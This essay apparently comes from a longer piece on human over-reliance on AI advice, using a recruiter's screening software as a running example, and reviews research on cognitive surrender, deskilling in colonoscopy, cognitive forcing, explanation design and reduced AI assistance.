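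Accepting a wrong answer can also be reasonable. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and someone who has seen ChatGPT solve many puzzles has good reason to trust it on another. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But whether it was sensible to follow the AI depends on what participants could have known. They didn't know it was nearly always wrong, and without feedback they had little to judge it by except its past performance on other questions. Their high confidence is harder to defend, since most people know that chatbots sometimes invent facts.

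### How far the results generalise

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is a preprint, and no one seems to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique. Its three experiments replicate each other, but all use the same seven puzzles. Papers by Jones and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people also accept wrong answers to other kinds of question, but these researchers too used AI that was wrong on purpose or almost always wrong.

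Errors in ordinary work may be easier or harder to spot than those in the puzzles. A recruiter who knows that a university has no law school will immediately catch a false claim that a candidate earned a law degree there. But a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, while a recruiter may need to find a certificate or call a former employer. People might accept even more wrong answers when they can't check them quickly.

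The error rates are a bigger problem for generalising. A chatbot that gets half its answers wrong gives people many chances to be misled, whereas good screening software might be wrong about one applicant in twenty. The experiments show how people react to a wrong answer, but the total harm also depends on how often they see one. Marcoccia and colleagues note that no one has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

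### When better AI leads to more mistakes

If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *d* is the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects, the share of decisions with an uncaught error is

*(1 − a)(1 − d)*

This leaves out correct answers that the user spoils. For the recruiter's 200 applications, with invented numbers, it gives:

| | AI accuracy | Errors she catches | Uncaught errors | In 200 applications |
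|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16 |
| Much better software, less checking | 95% | 20% | 4% | 8 |
| Slightly better software, hardly any checking | 90% | 10% | 9% | 18 |

Better software with less checking can therefore halve the number of errors she misses or increase it. If she stops checking, a small improvement in the software is more dangerous than a large one. With software that is 90% accurate, she has to catch at least 20% of the errors to do as well as before. Above 92%, she can't do worse even if she catches none, because the software makes fewer errors than she used to miss.

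People who already check very little have less to lose. If the recruiter catches only 20% of the errors made by software that is 80% accurate, 16% of her final answers are wrong. With software that is 84% accurate, she could stop checking altogether and have the same error rate. In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave, people corrected about 20% of the wrong answers they saw. If that is typical, over-reliance already lets most errors through, but better AI would nearly always reduce their number.

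Spoiled answers can also change the comparison. With *f* as the share of correct answers that the user makes wrong, the full error rate is

*(1 − a)(1 − d) + af*

Suppose that while carefully checking the original software, the recruiter also wrongly changes 5% of its correct recommendations. That adds 4 percentage points of error, for a total of 12%. The 9% in the table's third row is then an improvement as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 3% of the correct recommendations in that case. A company that records only the errors its staff fail to catch could mistake this improvement for a decline.

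The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. The eight errors that remain with the best software might all involve career-changers. If many companies use the same software, it could reject the same people at all of them, whereas recruiters working independently would make different mistakes.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The formula doesn't explain why *d* falls when *a* rises. Recruiters may put in less effort because checking seems less worthwhile. But people also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Visual search researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred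 did.

The two main explanations are that people who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image, and that they need stronger evidence before they report something, because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare. In the second case, they could be looking just as hard.

A standard model of detection can show how much the second explanation could matter for the recruiter. Suppose each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to her on some scale. Correct recommendations average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should overrule the software whenever the suspicion is above

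*1 + ½ ln(a / (1 − a))*

| AI accuracy | Threshold | Errors she catches | Correct advice she overrules | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

As the software's accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, the share of its errors that the recruiter catches falls by half, even though she examines every application as carefully as before. Her total mistakes still go down. The fall is suspicious only when it is much larger than this. In the earlier example, she caught just 10% of the errors made by software that was 90% accurate, while this model predicts she would catch 46%. A gap that large would suggest that she had stopped looking, or that she believed the software was far more accurate than it was.

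The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues is one of the closest tests, with automation, of whether people miss more errors when errors are rare. It doesn't clearly show this prevalence effect, but its groups were too small to rule one out. A direct test would plant the same errors in two sets of recommendations and add many more correct recommendations to the second set.

People can also miss frequent errors. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers they saw from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and without feedback they had no easy way to find out how often it was wrong.

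### What happens to skill

So far, the recruiter's ability has stayed the same. But if she lets the software assess candidates for a year, she may get worse at assessing them herself, and then *d* would fall even when she tries hard.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system was on some days and off others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

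In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

However, the study compared different groups of patients and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. The study also found no significant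 change in the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy or in the number of advanced adenomas.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the system to mark growths and looked less actively on the days it was off. If so, a reminder might reverse the drop much faster than retraining could restore a lost skill.

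Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
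| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before, adjusting for differences between patients. This study also had no comparison group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

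The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors in Norway, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Both ranges include a moderate decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

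Beginners are still learning, so they have less skill to lose. A Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI. It reports that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the difference in results.

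*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI for mathematics spent less time on problems and retained less knowledge. The paper interprets this as cognitive surrender on a large scale, and contrasts generative AI with calculators, which leave the reasoning to the student. This interpretation is plausible, but students may also have retained less because they spent less time on the problems, however carefully they read the AI's answers.

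Less effort doesn't always mean less learning, though. In two experiments by Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues, people practised writing cover letters with AI or alone and later took a writing test without AI. Those who had practised with AI put in less effort but improved more than those who had practised alone. In the second experiment, people who had only looked at an AI-written letter improved about as much as those who had practised with AI, which suggests that they learned from a good example.

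A reader can learn from a cover letter by noticing how it opens and which experience it mentions first, then copying both next time. The students who pasted a programming exercise into ChatGPT also received a good example, but they could submit it without reading it, and they remembered less afterwards. If the recruiter's software explained in two sentences why a career-changer's charity work suited the job, the recruiter might learn to recognise such cases herself, but she would learn very little from a score of 0.71, however accurate it was.

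## Ways to keep users engaged, and what they cost

Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they earned money for right ones and learned immediately whether they were right. The recruiter's employer can seldom give her such feedback, but it can change the software. The software could withhold its recommendation until she has thought about the applicant, explain the recommendation differently or do less of the work for her. These changes usually take more of her time or make the software less convenient, and they may also lead her to reject good advice.

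### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface feature that makes users think before they can accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

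The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, as in most AI tools. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

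| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly. In the version with a button for requesting advice, some people may have avoided wrong advice by never asking for it. But even if nobody had clicked the button, this would explain only about 14 of the 19 points by which forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong.

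Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that people were right on about 72% of those questions with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. The loss of five points is a rough estimate and could be chance, but it suggests that people also rejected or never looked at some correct advice. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and people respond in the same way whatever it is, forcing changes their accuracy by this many percentage points:

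*19(1 − a) − 5a*

That is a gain of 1 point when the AI is right 75% of the time, no change at about 79%, and a loss of 2.6 points at 90%. Forcing therefore seems best suited to fairly inaccurate systems, and few employers would knowingly buy one.

Forcing may still help with the cases that a good system handles badly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only where it is likely to improve the decision. The recruiter's software is correct for 90% of applicants overall but for only 11 of the 20 career-changers. If the estimates from the meal experiment applied to her, she would make about five fewer correct decisions with forcing on all 200 applications, but about one more with forcing on only the career-changers. A 30-second wait per application would add 100 minutes for all 200 and ten minutes for the career-changers.

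Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from overrelying on the AI. The average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that gave advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but found the task no more difficult. With forcing, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, though neither difference was significant.

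The evidence that people dislike designs that make them think is mostly correlational. People who trusted and liked their version of the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Effective designs may be unpleasant, or people who dislike an AI system may tend to ignore it and so avoid its mistakes. People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the system significantly less when it forced them to think, while people with a low need for cognition rated it about the same either way. People who enjoy thinking may object more to being made to do it, perhaps because they feel they would have thought anyway.

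### Questioning the AI's plan

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study judged a single suggestion. Generative AI increasingly produces a plan of several steps and then a long document based on it, which is much harder to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on such plans with 214 people who reviewed AI-written work, including a summary of product reviews, a persuasive essay and tidied-up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the document based on the plan repeated it.

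One group of participants had to choose a step of the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and document, and the researchers recorded whether they mentioned the error.

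People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed documents than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues say the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", yet their main comparison shows only that it worked better than another exercise. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound documents or in the overall workload they reported.

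The paper's accuracy results also conflict. In the main results, people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether a document contained an error. In an appendix, a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks ranks them last, at 33%, compared with 52% for people who did no exercise. The model may have counted wrong judgements as right ones by mistake, since it reverses two of the main findings: the order of the four groups, and that sound documents were easier to judge than those with errors.

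If that is right, the true figures would be 67% with the assumptions exercise and 48% without it. This would be much better evidence for the exercise than anything in the main results, although the difference wasn't significant in the appendix's stricter comparison of the groups (p = .33). If the model is correct as printed, the exercise may have done harm. Someone would need to check the original data before an employer relied on either interpretation.

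It makes sense that looking for assumptions would work better than asking "what if" questions. Suppose the recruiter's software plans to extract each applicant's job titles, count the years in relevant jobs and rank people by the total. If she asks what the second step assumes, she may realise that it gives a career-changer no credit for running a charity. She can answer what would happen if the second step failed, namely that the ranking would be wrong, without finding out whether it is.

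Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people include a similar example. One person skimmed a document and didn't know how to start checking it, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source material. Another complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

In the main experiment, people rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but doing both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues say that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but the experiment's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if question. People's opinions are a poor guide to which exercise works, but in this study they don't clearly favour the less effective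 one.

### Explaining more or explaining less

An explanation can help people catch an AI's error only if it makes the error visible. In the mazes Vasconcelos and colleagues used, the highlighted route went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave figures for its proposed replacements. When the AI was wrong, the most important ingredient was missing from the list, so people had to look back at the photograph to notice the omission.

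A recruiter could face the same problem. If the software fails to recognise a foreign law degree, its explanation might correctly show how much weight it gave to experience, languages and references, and look complete. She would find the mistake only by opening the application.

A *partial explanation* leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. The recruiter's software might point to a candidate's charity work without saying whether it counts for or against him, leaving her to decide whether running a charity is good preparation for the job. A *contrastive explanation* describes why the AI chose one option rather than a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues discuss work on both, including work by de Jong and colleagues on partial explanations. They report that these approaches have reduced over-reliance and in some cases improved learning without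 making people less accurate.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that full explanations can have opposing effects on the same person. They asked 200 people to classify prices with advice from an AI, and showed only some of them how individual features had influenced its recommendation. They looked separately at cases in which people gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice and cases in which people gave up a wrong one for correct advice.

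Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer people giving up correct judgements. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with giving up more correct judgements. The total effect is a sum:

*total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility*

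In a hypothetical case, an explanation could prevent six mistakes by improving people's understanding, but cause four by increasing their trust and three by making them feel less responsible. It would cause one more mistake than it prevented, even though people had read and understood it. Researchers who measured only the total number of mistakes might conclude that people had ignored the explanation.

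Matschak and colleagues did not find comparable effects when the advice was correct, so transparency had no matching benefit of helping people correct their own mistakes. They assigned the explanations but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so the results involving those two feelings are correlations. Someone who tends to defer to computers might both trust the AI and hold it responsible, without either feeling causing the other.

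These results can all be true because the tasks differ in what people can verify. People can check whether a route through a maze is possible, but seeing the features behind a price estimate only tells them what information the AI used, not whether the estimate is right. Explanations of that kind may reassure people more than they inform them. Leaving out part of an explanation should help most when the user knows enough to supply the missing part. For example, a recruiter can judge how much charity work should count, but she probably can't reconstruct how the software turned 40 features into a score of 0.71.

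### Giving less help

Another option is for the AI to do less of the task. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* compared three levels of help with note-taking. Thirty students each watched three short lectures and took notes, using a different version of the software for each lecture. One version gave them a transcript, one a short summary about every 15 seconds, and one a block of finished, structured notes every minute or two. Students could copy any of this into their own notes. After each lecture they took a test without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

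| | Transcript | Short summaries | Finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score without notes | 11.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Score after revising with notes | 13.3 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Copied AI passages that students edited | 26% | 40% | 8% |
| Self-rated mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with "I am fully engaged" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Students did better from memory after using the short summaries than with the finished notes open. The notes were well organised, but the students had done little of the organising. One admitted to "zoning out", and another had expected the notes to help in the test but couldn't remember where anything was.

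Students with the transcript had the least help, but they did not get the best results. They had to pick out the important points from spoken language while the lecture continued, and they said that reading the transcript took much more effort. Much of that effort went into deciphering the text, which left less for understanding the lecture. Students with the short summaries avoided this work but still had to decide what mattered and how it fitted together.

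In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, students did not report significantly different effort or engagement across the three conditions, so their ratings alone do not support the title. The evidence that finished notes made them less engaged comes from their test scores, how little they edited the notes and what they said in interviews. This is reasonable evidence, especially as people may not notice when they stop thinking, but the test measured learning rather than engagement.

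The paper also reports that students preferred the finished notes. They rated these significantly higher than the transcript for quality, enjoyment and future use, but not significantly higher than the short summaries. So the summaries, which helped students learn most, may have been nearly as popular as the finished notes, which helped them least. Everyone spent the same time on the lecture, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much time each version would save at work.

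It also doesn't show whether students would have noticed mistakes in the AI's notes, because the researchers had checked the summaries and finished notes for accuracy. A student who edits a summary might be more likely to find an error in it, or might focus on the wording and miss the error. All the students had said they found note-taking difficult, so the results may differ for people who take good notes without help.

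Recruitment software could offer something like the short summaries by extracting facts from each application and leaving the recruiter to judge them. She would see "ran a charity with 12 staff for six years" instead of a finished profile and a score. This would take her longer than accepting a ranking but less time than reading everything. It would also make a missing degree harder to notice unless she opened the original application.

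### When more thinking is not enough

Most of these remedies assume that people accept wrong advice because they don't think enough. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They expect that help which makes people think about the information will teach them more about the task and make them less likely to accept incorrect suggestions. If so, a system designed to improve people's decisions should also improve their learning.

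The researchers tested systems that vary the kind of help they give. First, 142 people made a series of decisions about exercise prescriptions while the software randomly varied this help. For example, people sometimes saw an explanation without a recommendation, or had to ask for the AI's advice. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, a method for finding which actions lead to the best results, to these records to work out what help to give to whom and when. The system could take into account how certain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed mental effort.

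Buçinca and colleagues built some versions to make people's decisions as accurate as possible and others to help them learn. They measured how accurate the decisions were and used questions afterwards to test what people had learned. They treat learning as requiring engagement, so the answers to those questions are an indirect sign of how much people thought.

In two more experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the versions built for accuracy consistently led to better decisions than the other kinds of support. In some cases, people and the AI together did better than either would have done alone. Learning was much harder to improve. The version built for learning taught people significantly more than the version built for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

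Better decisions and more learning therefore did not reliably go together. One likely reason is that a system can prevent over-reliance without making anyone think harder. If the recruiter's software is unsure about a career-changer, it can withhold its recommendation. She then can't accept wrong advice from it, whether she studies his application or guesses. This is probably better for the applicant, but it doesn't show that she is more engaged.

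The experiments don't completely separate engagement from over-reliance. People might think hard during a short experiment and still learn too little to affect their later answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal for learning was weak and that none of the kinds of assistance they tested reliably improved it. But given these results, it is risky to treat better decisions as evidence that a remedy has increased engagement.

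The earlier meal experiment has more direct evidence that the two don't always go together. When advice was immediate, people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking more, accepted the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a low need for cognition. The second group didn't benefit from relying on wrong advice less, because they made more mistakes of their own. Both groups were right only 8 or 9% of the time.

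Need for cognition is a general tendency, so it doesn't measure how hard someone thought about a particular meal. People who scored high may have read the AI's explanation more carefully and found it convincing. Those who scored low may have paid less attention to both the photograph and the advice. Either way, counting accepted errors would have made the low scorers look more careful than they were.

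Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong choices in both groups, to 57% and 37%, but the change was statistically significant only for people with a high need for cognition. Both groups found the right ingredient more often, by a similar 21 and 17 points. The group with a high need for cognition benefited more only when people also had to choose the best replacement. So whether forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, as Buçinca and colleagues worry, depends on the part of the task.

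Whether the recruiter thinks hard and whether she accepts wrong advice are two separate questions, which leaves four possibilities when the software wrongly recommends an applicant:

| | She accepts the wrong advice | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks hard | She reads the whole application but doesn't know that his licence is no longer valid | She notices that two of his jobs overlap and queries the dates |
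| She thinks little | She invites everyone in the top eight | She dislikes the software and ignores whatever it recommends |

A remedy that only makes a recruiter think harder is meant for the one who invites the top eight. It does nothing for the one who doesn't know about the licence, because she needs better information or training. It might help the one who ignores the software, but an employer who looked only at over-reliance would never notice that she also rejects good recommendations.

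Making people ask for advice, which is one version of forcing, could create more recruiters like her. In their 2024 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a low need for cognition were unlikely to ask for the AI's help when it was available only on request, so they avoided its mistakes but also missed its correct advice. An employer might be pleased that these recruiters had stopped copying the software, without realizing that they had stopped only because they no longer looked at it.

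### Remedies that take attention to the tool

None of these experiments measured cognitive absorption, so we can only infer how the remedies they tested affect it. Any remedy that gives people more to do inside the software could in principle absorb them in the tool instead of the decision.

The assumptions exercise may be one way to keep users engaged. People had to examine only one step of the AI's plan, but on average they examined several. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people were actively engaged, not just trying to get through the exercise. It could also mean that some of them enjoyed the multiple-choice questions, which were a little like a quiz. A recruiter, for example, could spend ten minutes guessing what the software had assumed without checking whether any of the assumptions was true of the applicant.

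The interviews make this less likely, at least for the writing tasks. People often went back to the source material while answering the questions, including some who had barely looked at it before. An exercise that sends people back to the evidence probably does less harm through absorption than one they can complete without leaving the chat window. The recruiter's software could prompt her to find the sentence in the application that supports its assumption.

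Short summaries might also become absorbing, because people can keep selecting, moving and rewording them. Students using them copied and edited more of the AI's material than they did with the transcript. They also used a feature that monitored the rest of the lecture for a chosen topic an average of 7.4 times, compared with 1.9 with finished notes. Use varied so much between students (a standard deviation of 30) that a few heavy users may account for most of the difference. Students learned most with the summaries, so absorption evidently didn't spoil the results on average, but it could have for those few.

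An explanation that let the recruiter change the weight of each qualification and watch the ranking change would be riskier, because she could spend all afternoon exploring it without opening an application. The research described here did not test this kind of explanation. If the explanation also made the software seem more competent, as the explanations in the price experiment apparently did, she would see less reason to check the ranking.

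A 30-second wait is unlikely to absorb anyone, but the recruiter may spend it answering an email. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own opinion while they waited, and those people could already see the photograph of the meal. The recruiter would likewise need to see the application during the wait, with the software's score still hidden.
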